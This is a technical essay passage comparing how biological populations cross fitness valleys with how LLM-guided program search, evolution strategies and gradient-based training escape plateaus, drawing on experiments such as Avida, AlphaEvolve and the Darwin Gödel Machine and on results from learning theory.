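Researchers can test whether rewarded intermediate steps make a difference by rerunning evolution on a computer with the rewards removed. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) did this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, using a system called Avida. Its digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. Programs that perform logical operations on numbers receive extra processor time and so reproduce faster.

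EQU, the most complex of the nine rewarded operations, checks whether the corresponding digits of two binary numbers match. The programs have only one basic logical instruction and must use it at least five times to perform EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did.

Populations reached EQU by many different paths, so no particular simpler operation was necessary. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it depended on many earlier ones. In some cases, one of those earlier mutations was harmful when it appeared. Some populations therefore crossed small valleys, but only after rewarded steps had brought them close to EQU.

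The experiment is strong evidence that intermediate rewards matter in this system. It does not show that EQU is impossible without them, because 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per population at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose operations that share parts with EQU. In nature, useful intermediates of this kind may not exist for every complex trait.

### Citrate and bacteria

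Weissman and colleagues mention citrate use in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* as a possible example of a trait that requires several mutations. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Lenski's long-term experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations, in a growth medium that contained citrate throughout. One of them began to use the citrate after about 31,500 generations.

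Blount, Borland and Lenski investigated the delay in 2008 by restarting evolution from frozen samples of this population. None of the roughly nine trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations evolved the ability, but cells descended from later samples did so repeatedly. Something that arose between the early and later samples had made the final step more likely.

The bacteria may not have crossed a fitness valley to use citrate. Quandt and colleagues reported in 2015 that one important earlier mutation helped them grow on acetate, another food source, so selection could have favoured the mutation for that benefit alone. In 2016, Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for them directly, which suggests that the long wait in the original experiment was partly due to its conditions. Citrate use is therefore weak evidence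 that a population passed through a harmful intermediate stage, though it is good evidence that an innovation can depend on earlier mutations.

### Measured landscapes

Biologists can also build many versions of a gene and measure each one. Krug (2019), in *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes*, describes a study by Weinreich and colleagues of five mutations in a bacterial resistance gene that together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of the mutations and found that every step increases resistance in only 18 of the 120 possible orders.

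Valleys block 85% of the 120 direct paths, but a population that always moves uphill can still reach the best combination of mutations along the other 18. A later analysis also allowed mutations to appear and then revert, which raised the number of possible paths to more than 18 billion. Only 27 of these were open, nine more than with direct paths alone.

*A Rugged yet Easily Navigable Fitness Landscape* (Papkou and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on an *E. coli* gene that affects resistance to trimethoprim. The experiment covered more than 260,000 versions of the gene, made by varying nine DNA letters in all possible combinations. The landscape had 514 peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest ones. Chance strongly influenced which peak a simulated population reached.

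Both studies measure resistance or growth under one antibiotic in the laboratory. A mutation that helps under those conditions may be harmful under others, and vice versa.

### Do many dimensions turn peaks into passes?

Wright's critic Ronald Fisher doubted that populations get stuck on fitness peaks. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid, since each position can change to any of 19 others. If even one of those neighbours is fitter, the protein is not at a peak and the population can still improve by a single mutation.

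Krug recounts a related argument by John Maynard Smith. If each protein has n neighbours and a fraction p of all proteins works, a large connected network of working proteins is likely to exist when

p · n > 1

If each protein has 1,900 neighbours and slightly more than one protein in 1,900 works, evolution could travel far without passing through a broken protein. The argument treats working proteins as randomly scattered and doesn't show that fitness rises along the way.

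In 1987, Kauffman and Levin worked out what happens if every genotype has a random fitness unrelated to that of its neighbours. With L sites in two possible states, a genotype has a probability of 1/(L + 1) of being fitter than all L of its neighbours, which makes it a peak where a population can get stuck. Going from 10 sites to 20 lowers the share of genotypes that are peaks from 9% to 5%. But the number of genotypes grows about a thousandfold, so the number of peaks rises from about 93 to about 50,000.

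The number of alternatives at each site also matters. Krug reviews results for very long random genomes in which the start and the goal differ at every site and fitness is ranked from 0 to 1. With two possible states per site, an uphill path is likely only if the goal ranks more than 0.88 above the start. The threshold falls to about 0.51 with the four letters of DNA and about 0.16 with twenty amino acids, because having more states creates more ways around each obstacle. This supports Fisher, but only if every state can change directly into every other. If the states form a row of three or more and each can change only into the next, there is almost never an uphill path from one end to the other.

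These results concern whether a path exists. Even if one does, a population may take a different path and end on a low peak. Real landscapes are smoother than random ones because similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness, so the count of 50,000 peaks and the thresholds do not apply to them directly.

The measured landscapes cover too few dimensions to settle the dispute. Papkou and colleagues varied nine letters of a gene about 480 letters long, so they tested only 27 of each sequence's roughly 1,440 single-letter neighbours. Some of the 514 peaks may have an uphill step elsewhere in the gene.

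## Searching with populations of programs and of network weights

An evolving population depends on random mutations, and a change that needs several of them at once is rare. Some AI systems keep selection but use a language model to write the mutations, so a whole program can change in one step. Others mutate the weights of a network directly.

### Language models that rewrite programs

The loop has four steps:

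1. The system picks one or more parent programs from those it has stored.
2. A language model receives them in a prompt, often with their scores, and writes a changed version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system decides whether to store the new program, then starts again.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this loop to evolve short functions for mathematical constructions and packing problems. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works on larger programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve's language model varies some of the better programs in the population. In most systems of this kind, the language model's weights stay the same.

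According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve ranks the programs in its store by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when the store is full. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two ways to keep the programs varied. In an island model, separate groups of programs evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members, much like the partly isolated groups in Wright's theory. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell, so a long program with a high score does not displace a short one with a lower score.

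### A run that stalled for hundreds of generations

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, examined the code behind several stalled runs. In one task, the program had to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. A score of 1 matches AlphaEvolve's published total of 2.635. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, wrote one new program per generation for 512 generations. The search was greedy, meaning it always continued from the best program so far and accepted a new one only if it scored higher.

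| Generation | Best score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.36 | Initial program |
| 88 | 0.67 | Better rows of circles |
| 321 | 0.79 | New vertical spacing |
| 327 | 0.82 | Another new spacing |
| 438 | 0.983 | First use of a numerical optimiser |

For the first 437 generations, the model proposed only programs that laid out the circles by hand and fixed their radii in advance. No such program scored above about 0.89 in any run. In generation 438, the model first proposed a program that used scipy, a Python library with numerical optimisers, to adjust positions and radii together.

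The first program that used scipy immediately beat the old one, so the search did not have to pass through worse programs. It had been held up because the language model had not yet proposed using scipy. Another run with the same settings first used scipy in generation 13 and reached 0.998 by generation 24.

Luck could explain much of this difference. If each proposal had a 1% chance of using scipy, about 1.2% of runs would go 437 generations without it, and the chance of at least one such delay in ten runs would be about 12%. But every prompt included the current best program, which may have made the model more likely to propose yet another layout of rows.

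Random mutation would have taken far longer. The line "from scipy.optimize import minimize" has 35 characters, and typing it by chance on a keyboard with 95 symbols would take about 10⁶⁹ attempts. Even then, the line alone would not raise the score. Older methods of program evolution swap larger building blocks, but people have to supply the blocks in advance. A language model was trained on many programs that use optimisers, so it can write the import, the constraints and the call in a single edit. In the combination lock, this is like setting a whole group of digits at once.

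People can also put the missing idea into the prompt. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that their system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. Xing and colleagues point out that the system's prompt recommended scipy's optimisers. Part of the speed may therefore come from that hint.

New information helped in other tasks too. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that draws on outside research before it writes code. This raised the best score from 2.735 to 2.981 on a circle-packing task and from 0.797 to 0.815 on a molecular task, and the gains often came in sudden jumps. In *CVEvolve* (2026), an open-source version of AlphaEvolve levelled off after 500 iterations with an error of 0.23 on held-out data. A language model that could also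 inspect the data and build its own tests found a program with an error of 0.12. Scores in this kind of search can therefore stop improving because of limits on what the model knows or is allowed to look at, even when better programs exist.

### Early successes that mislead the search

An idea that helps in one task can hurt in another. Xing and colleagues also asked for 16 points arranged so that the shortest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the longest. On this task, programs with scipy scored 0.14 lower on average than programs without it, whereas in circle packing they scored 0.35 higher. A simple formula that puts 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one scores 0.96.

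In generation 8, one run settled on an optimiser program that scored 0.67, and it accepted nothing in the remaining 504 generations. In a successful run, the programs that led to the formula scored 0.72, 0.86 and 0.89, and the stuck run would have accepted any of them. It probably stalled because the language model kept producing variations on the optimiser.

In a third task, the points had to lie inside a triangle. One program penalised every point outside the triangle by the same amount, regardless of distance, so its optimiser had no slope to follow back inside. Of the next 466 programs derived from it, 465 scored zero.

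Results therefore vary widely between runs, and published records usually come from the best run. FunSearch reported success in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, ten runs have about a 25% chance of at least one success, and it takes about 100 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

Xing and colleagues divided the 512 calls among ten runs instead of giving them all to one, and gave more calls to the promising runs. Across eight combinations of model and task, this raised the average score by 12.3% over the best of three systems with archives. The largest gains are uncertain. On the triangle task with Qwen3-8B, for example, the average rose from 0.74 to 0.87, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.17.

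### Why archives keep weaker programs

An archive can keep the first version of an idea even if it scored badly, so the search may build on it later, whereas a greedy search cannot return to it. Unlike a harmful mutation in a natural population, a stored program can remain available indefinitely for a change that makes it useful.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, run and edit software. Each agent rewrites its own code, while the language model inside it stays fixed. The system picks parents mainly from agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies records of its own test results, selects an improvement and adds it to its code to create a new agent. The system archives every new agent that can still edit software, even if it scores worse than its parent.

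The best score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, and also ran the comparison on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
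| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Initial agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Comparing the full system with the version without an archive exaggerates the value of keeping weaker agents, because that version also cannot return to its own best agent. A version that always continues from the best agent is a fairer comparison. The full system beats it by 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, though the Polyglot gap is only four of 50 tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although these repeats covered only the full system.

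The idea of keeping weaker candidates is older than language models. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores their distance from the goal. This can help in a maze where the direct route towards the exit ends in a wall, because a robot selected for getting close to the exit would stay at the wall. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, evolves environments together with the agents that learn in them. It also tries agents from one environment in another, so a skill learned in one can be the starting point for learning in the other.

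Two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change how the search chooses or makes improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so a low-scoring agent can be a good parent if its descendants do well. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements, a procedure that people had fixed by hand in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

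### When an archive is worth its cost

An archive system spends part of its budget on programs that may never lead to better ones, and with a small budget this can outweigh the benefit. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, each run on circle packing used 512 calls to Qwen3-8B. Greedy search scored 0.999 on average, while two archive systems, OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, scored 0.83 and 0.77. A third, ShinkaEvolve, also scored 0.999, but with the hint about scipy. With the larger Qwen3-14B on the 16-point task, all three archive systems scored above 0.99 and greedy search scored 0.98.

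This comparison somewhat favours greedy search. Its scores closely match those from the best of ten ways of dividing the calls between more generations and more attempts per generation, but no such selection was made for the archive systems. Xing and colleagues also cite ThetaEvolve's observation that small program stores improve faster at first, while large ones do better in long runs.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives contrary evidence. On the 26-circle problem, a simpler evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system, and on a 32-circle problem only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. But *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new packing records for $28 with a single script without an evolutionary database. These results suggest that an archive helps most when the budget is large and good ideas need several rounds of development,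 but that one good proposal may be enough for circle packing.

### Landscapes with many peaks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, tried to map the space these searches explore. They recorded runs of up to 2,000 programs on six tasks and compared six language models. Each program is a point on the map, and a line connects it to every program the language model derived from it.

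The maps had many separate peaks of similar height, especially for routing and packing problems. They also lacked a funnel, a broad slope that leads from most starting points towards the best region. Good programs were harder to find in some tasks than in others. In most of the routing and packing tasks, about 80% of the programs had scores in the best fifth of the range. In a task to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% were far from the best, because small changes to a formula often alter its predictions greatly. In a task about driving a car up a hill, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and hardly any fell in between, so the best score found by a search would stay on a long plateau and then jump.

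The language model also affected the map. On a route-planning task, programs averaged 4.8 connections with Qwen-Turbo and 2.2 with DeepSeek-Chat. Larger populations covered more of the space, while populations of 2 or 5 mostly refined the programs they already had.

Unlike in the measured landscapes of genes, two programs on these maps are neighbours only if the language model turned one into the other during the run. A peak is a program that none of the recorded changes improved, but another prompt or a stronger model might produce a change that does. The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-Mini, are also several generations old.

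### Proposals that return to the same programs

Large edits can cross a wide gap in one step, but they are less useful if the language model keeps making the same ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested for this repetition by removing selection. They had a language model change a small program that controlled an agent on a grid 300 times in a row, and they accepted every valid change. To separate changes in structure from changes in detail, they reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps its loops and conditions but replaces the specific actions and directions with placeholders.

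Across 150 chains with 50 differently worded prompts, the model visited a median of about 10 skeletons, and fewer than 20 in 87% of the chains. A traditional method that replaces random parts of the program visited about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the prompt affected the number of skeletons visited, in ways that were hard to predict. A request for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed with one skeleton in some chains, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225. The model comparison is weaker evidence than the prompt comparison because it used only one chain per prompt.

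The experiment never scored the programs, so a high count of skeletons does not show that they are any good. Selection might push a search out of these loops. The programming language was tiny, and models may vary their proposals more in Python. Still, the results fit the stalled runs above, in which the language model spent hundreds of generations on one family of programs.

ShinkaEvolve, by Lange and colleagues, tries to filter out such repeats before evaluating them. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares that list with those of stored programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system can reject the program without running it. This saves evaluations but does not supply the missing idea. If a model proposes the necessary edit once in 10,000 attempts,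 a different prompt, another model or outside information may help more than a larger archive.

### Evolution strategies on network weights

Evolution strategies apply random variation to the weights of a neural network. In each round, the method makes N copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy and measures its reward. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

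rₖ = J(θ + σεₖ)

θ ← θ + (α / Nσ) · Σ rₖεₖ

Here J is the reward, εₖ the random direction for copy k, σ the size of the noise and α the step size. For example, with a single weight, two copies and σ = 0.1, if adding 0.1 to the weight gives a reward of 0.6 and subtracting 0.1 gives 0.4, the sum divided by Nσ is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1. This is the slope of the reward between the two points, and it is positive, so the weight increases.

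The method needs only the rewards, so it works even when answers are scored as just right or wrong. If every copy scores zero, the update is also zero, so the method gets stuck, as GRPO does.

On average, the update follows the slope of a smoothed reward landscape, where each point's reward is averaged over its surroundings. The smoothing largely removes barriers much narrower than σ but leaves wider ones.

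In 2025, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters in this way and got results competitive with reinforcement learning. Populations of about 30 copies were enough, which is surprising with so many weights. If the reward has a constant slope, the random sideways part of an update is larger than the useful part by a factor of about √(D/N), where D is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. For a billion weights and 30 copies, that factor is about 5,800.

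*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most of this sideways movement does little harm because the reward depends strongly on only a few directions. If only 100 directions affect the reward, the sideways part within those 100 is about √(100/30) ≈ 1.8 times as large as the useful part, however many other weights there are. Many different random changes can then produce the same improvement.

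Liang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science and everyday reasoning questions. At every model size, small populations contained changes that raised the reward, as the hypothesis predicts. However, they did not measure the full curvature of the reward, so the evidence that only a small number of directions are important is indirect. Because such models can partly solve these tasks before fine-tuning, the results also do not show that a small population could find an ability the model lacks entirely.

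### Rewards that rise and then fall

Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics problems and found that, with fixed settings, the reward often rose quickly, peaked and then declined. This happened with evolution strategies and, less clearly, with GRPO. They measured the reward on the training problems, so a failure to generalise to new problems cannot explain the decline.

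They explain it with a simple model of the region around the best weights:

reward ≈ best reward − ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the distance from the best point in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. Each round shrinks xᵢ by a fraction αλᵢ and adds random noise of size ασ/√N. Steep directions therefore settle after about 1/(αλᵢ) rounds, and flat ones take much longer. Solving for the long run shows that noise eventually costs about

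ασ²/(4N)

of reward per direction, whether the direction is steep or flat, as long as αλᵢ is small.

In a simulation with 128 directions, 16 had a curvature of 1 and the other 112 had a curvature of 0.05. The steep directions settle about 20 times sooner and produce the early rise in reward. The flat ones account for 88% of the reward eventually lost to noise, but this loss builds up slowly. If the weights start close to their best values in the flat directions, as they may after pre-training, the reward first rises and then falls.

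By this formula, doubling the population or halving the step size halves the eventual loss. Training longer with the same settings does not restore the peak, so saving copies of the model during training is useful.

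## Where the population model fits training and where it misleads

Evolution strategies estimate a slope from random changes and their rewards, so they closely resemble gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a match with gradient descent for a simpler case, in which a single network mutates at random and keeps or rejects each mutation. This is the best argument for applying evolutionary theory to training, but the proof leaves out most of what distinguishes a population from a single network.

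### Mutations that follow the gradient

The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Measure the resulting change in the loss, ΔU.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss did not rise. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restore the old weights.

The constant β determines how strict the selection is. For very small mutations, the weights x follow

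dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

Averaged over many runs from the same start, the procedure performs gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. It drifts downhill because it keeps every downhill mutation but rejects a few of the uphill ones, and it rejects more of them where the slope is steeper.

For one weight on a slope of 1, with σ = 0.01 and β = 10, the average drift is 0.0005 per step, far less than the random jitter of about 0.01. But total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while total jitter grows only with the square root of that number, so both reach 0.2 after 400 steps, and drift is larger from then on.

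If β is infinite, the procedure never accepts a higher loss, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) · ∇U/|∇U| + random noise

Under strict selection, only the direction of the gradient matters. When the slope is a thousand times weaker, ordinary gradient descent moves a thousand times more slowly, but strict selection keeps its speed. This advantage shrinks in practice because a weak slope requires smaller mutations, since with larger ones the curvature of the landscape outweighs the slope.

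In simulations by Whitelam and colleagues, the match held for both shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size. The proof doesn't cover methods in which many networks exchange information or mutations change a network's structure.

The nearest biological counterpart to training is a small population in which each mutation either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield describe older models that treat such a population as one diffusing particle, with population size playing the role of β. The equivalence therefore covers this process, called sequential fixation, but not stochastic tunnelling, in which a rare lineage crosses the valley while the rest of the population stays on the peak.

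### What selection can learn

Computer scientists have also asked which abilities selection can produce at all in a reasonable time. In the model of Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, an organism responds to n inputs, each +1 or −1, and an unknown ideal function f gives the best response. The performance of the organism's own function r is

performance = average of f(x) · r(x)

A function's performance is 1 if it always agrees with the target function and 0 if they agree half the time. In each generation, a limited number of mutants are tested on a limited sample of situations. If any mutants beat the current function by a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about as well may replace it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any target function in the class, from any starting function, with resources that grow only polynomially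 with n.

Valiant proved that simple "and" rules, such as "x₁ and x₄ are both +1", are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. A mutation adds, removes or swaps one variable, so with n variables there are only about n² mutants to test.

Parities are not evolvable. A parity depends on whether an odd or even number of the inputs in some hidden subset are +1. Two different parities agree exactly half the time, so every wrong guess scores zero, even if it is only one input away from the right subset. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion possible subsets. But a program that can examine individual examples can find the right one from only about 50 examples, because each example supplies an equation about which inputs belong to the subset.

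Selection fails here because it receives only a total score for each mutant. Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes of functions are the ones an algorithm can learn efficiently from correlations alone. Such an algorithm picks a function g and receives the average of f(x) · g(x) with a small error, where f is the ideal function, but it never sees an example. In *Robustness of Evolvability*, Feldman found that this limit stays the same under many other rules for mutation and selection. According to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), it also stays the same if the ideal function changes slowly.

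Feldman proved that measuring fitness by squared error, or any other non-linear loss, makes the model strictly more powerful. Squared error includes the average of r(x)², which gives information about how the inputs are distributed but none about f. This gives no advantage if the distribution is already known.

### The same limit in one-pass training

The gradient of the squared loss has two parts. If y is the correct answer and r(x) the network's output, it equals

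−2 · average of y · ∇r(x) + 2 · average of r(x) · ∇r(x)

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the first part contains the correct answer, and that this part is a correlation. Gradient descent on fresh examples therefore gets the same kind of information about its target as selection does in Valiant's model.

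Abbe and colleagues found that the computing time of one-pass training, as given by the leap, matches the lower limit for methods that use correlations. One-pass training is less efficient in its use of examples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) reports that if the target depends on a single direction in d-dimensional space and has leap p of 2 or more, one-pass training needs about d^(p−1) examples, while the lower limit for methods that use correlations is d^(p/2). *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that standard one-pass training needs about d^(p−1) steps, which earlier work had shown for a simplified version.

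### Using an example twice

A second step on the same examples can get past this limit. Lee and colleagues illustrate why with a single hidden unit whose weights start at zero. The first step moves the weights by a multiple of y · x. In the second step, the same example produces an update proportional to

y · s′(c · y) · x

Here s′ is the slope of the unit's response, and c depends on the learning rate. Because y now also appears inside a non-linear function, the update contains y², y³ and higher powers.

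Using examples twice helps with the earlier target z³ − 3z. This target is uncorrelated with z, so the first step gives the network no information about that direction. But the average of y³ · z is 324, and a network that uses its examples twice can detect this correlation.

For targets that are polynomials in one direction, Lee and colleagues proved that reusing examples lowers the number of examples needed to about d, regardless of the leap. The table uses d = 1,000 and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

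| Leap | One pass | Limit for correlations | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 6 | 10¹⁵ | 1 billion | 1,000 |

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples per step, on a target proportional to z³ − 3z. Two steps on the same batch turned the hidden unit noticeably towards the right direction. A network given a new batch at every step learned nothing, although it was trained on more data. The paper's proof also refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the requirement no further than about d^(leap/2).

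Symmetric targets take more steps to learn. If a target has the same value at z and −z, so does every power of it, and none of them correlates with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that training cannot find the direction of z in any fixed number of steps, however often it reuses the batch. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, training still needs only about d examples to learn symmetric polynomials, but the number of steps also grows with d.

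The learning rate must also be large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) proved in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that if the first step is small, the higher powers of y become too weak and training again needs about d^(p−1) examples. They obtained a similar gain without reusing batches by updating the output layer with a high learning rate before updating the hidden layer.

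Most of these proofs assume normally distributed inputs and modified training. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect in standard training with several passes over the data, where the model sees other examples before one repeats. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) notes that earlier results for training on the whole dataset at every step left it unclear whether the gain came from reusing data or from extra parameters.

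This is a precise way in which training can do more than selection in Valiant's model, but the advantage depends on how the population is scored. If fitness were the fourth power of the error, (y − r)⁴, its expansion would include the term −4y³r, so selection would also have access to y³.

The gain also disappears when y can only be +1 or −1, because every function of y is then a constant plus a multiple of y. Reusing data therefore doesn't provide this shortcut for a parity or for the product z₁z₂z₃z₄. Next-token prediction resembles this case, since each token is either the right one or not. So the leap formula can greatly overestimate the length of plateaus when a network learns numerical answers from repeated data, but this mechanism gives no reason to expect shorter plateaus in language model pre-training.

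### A direction for every weight

A search method that uses mutations has to try each one to learn its effect, while one gradient calculation gives the slope for all the weights. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from the best weights, in D dimensions. A method that keeps only improvements and always uses the best mutation size needs about 3.4 · D trials to halve the distance, or about 3.4 million trials for a million weights. Gradient descent with a step size of one half halves the distance in one step.

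Only directions that affect the loss count towards D. With 100 such directions, mutation needs about 340 trials, which fits Liang and colleagues' explanation of why small populations are enough to fine-tune large models.

The effect of model size on the time to cross a flat region depends on the search method. Random mutation takes longer when more weights are relevant, while extra width hardly changes the time for gradient descent. Gradient descent loses this advantage if the signal is missing altogether, because the slope is then zero for every weight.

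### Height, width and number of copies

The wait to cross a barrier depends mainly on its height for a noisy network and on its width for a population. The next table compares the earlier example, a population of a million with one harmful intermediate, to a network facing a barrier five times as high as its noise level. It accounts for how the barrier's shape affects the time between attempts, which is proportional to width squared divided by height.

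| Change | Population, in generations | Network, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 150 |
| Twice as deep or high | 400,000 | 11,000 |
| Half as wide again | 2 billion | 330 |
| Twice the population or batch size | 100,000 | 22,000 |

For the population, "half as wide again" means three mutations instead of two. The last row assumes that doubling the batch size halves the strength of the noise.

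The most likely exit from a plateau therefore differs between the two models. A population is most likely to leave where the valley is narrowest, while a network trained with noise is most likely to leave where the barrier is lowest. Adding resources also has opposite effects, since a larger population has more chances to find the right mutations, while a larger batch reduces the noise that would carry the network across.

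The figures for the network assume idealised noise and a true barrier, so they only illustrate the trend.

### Changes that designers make

The waiting times for crossing fitness valleys assume that the landscape stays the same. Developers can change the landscape during a plateau, in the direction they want.

One way is to change the data or the objective, for instance by adding a stepping stone such as z₁z₂ to the target z₁z₂z₃z₄.

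Natural environments can provide stepping stones too. Valiant suggests that evolution as a whole proceeds through a series of targets, each made reachable by a lucky combination of the environment and the results of earlier stages. Developers need less luck because they can choose the stages, but they have to know which ones will help, and this was not obvious in Prakash and Buvanesh's search puzzles.

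When developers can intervene, the end of a plateau depends on how soon someone finds a useful change, so a waiting time calculated for the original task no longer predicts it.

Developers can also add parameters midway. Suppose they add a hidden unit to a network and set its output weight, a, to zero. The network's output stays the same, but the squared loss now has a slope in a new direction:

slope for a = −2 · average of (remaining error × activity of the new unit)

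If the unit's activity correlates with the remaining error, this slope is not zero, and gradient descent can start to improve the network again, even if the old weights were at a local minimum. A barrier measured in the smaller network therefore does not show that the larger one is stuck.

The slope shows that some improvement is possible, but not that following it leads to a much better solution. If the missing part is a product of many inputs, a random new unit will hardly correlate with the error, and the plateau may continue.

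Adding units to a network resembles gene duplication in evolution, where one copy of a gene can change while the other keeps its original function. But duplications happen by chance, while a developer can add thousands of units at once and choose where to put them.

### Methods that do resemble selection

The population model fits program search best because the evaluator returns scores without a gradient, several versions of a program can coexist, and progress stalls until the right proposal appears.

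Suppose improving a program requires two edits, the first of which lowers its score, and a language model has a 1% chance of proposing each. A greedy search rejects the first edit on its own, so it needs both in one proposal. If the edits are independent, that takes about 10,000 proposals. A search with an archive can keep the lower-scoring program. If 5% of later proposals start from that program, the improvement takes about 2,100 proposals, 100 to find the first edit and 2,000 to find the second.

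The intermediate program's score matters only because it affects how often the search selects that program as a parent. The number of separate edits needed still matters a great deal, as the number of mutations does in a fitness valley. But a language model can write many lines in one edit, so the number needed depends on what the model tends to propose, and the proof for small mutations does not apply.

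Evolution strategies use the same kind of information as selection, since each copy of the network returns only a total score. Like Valiant's organisms, they get no guidance from a task in which every partial solution scores the same. They do not cross valleys by tunnelling, because the method combines all the copies into a single set of weights after each round, so no separate lineage can survive in a valley until the next improvement. A valley's width still matters, but only because the method smooths the reward landscape.

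Reinforcement learning fits in part, because the reward selects among varied answers and, as in a population, cannot favour one that never appears.

A reinforcement learning plateau can be much more sensitive to the starting probability than the spread of a mutation is. A mutation that gives a 5% advantage needs about 180 generations to rise from 0.01% of a population to half of it, and about 280 from one in a million. The simple model of the reward plateau, with 768 attempts per step and a 3% boost per success, takes about 430 steps from 0.01% and 43,000 from one in a million. Each individual with a useful mutation adds its own offspring, whereas each success in this model multiplies the answer's probability by a fixed factor, which adds little while the probability is tiny.

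Selection removes variation from a population, and new mutations replace some of it. Reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of a model's answers, but it samples new answers from the model's own probabilities, so an answer that training makes very unlikely is rarely sampled again. This may help explain why, in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, trained models failed on some problems they could solve before training.

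Reinforcement learning changes weights that all of a model's answers share, whereas selection in a population acts on separate individuals. A reward on one problem can therefore make the model more likely to solve another that it has never solved, which is how practice on smaller puzzles can end a plateau on larger ones.

### Extra parameters in evolution

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that having many adjustable parts helps natural selection find general solutions, much as it helps neural networks. Size is therefore an easy difference to exaggerate between training and evolution.

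The argument starts from double descent, a pattern in the errors that trained systems make on new data. As a system gains parameters, these errors first fall, then rise as it begins to memorise its training examples, then fall again once it has many more parameters than it needs to fit those examples. One explanation is that simple, general solutions occupy larger regions of the parameter space, so learning is more likely to reach them. Another is that spare parameters help the system separate real patterns from coincidences in the data.

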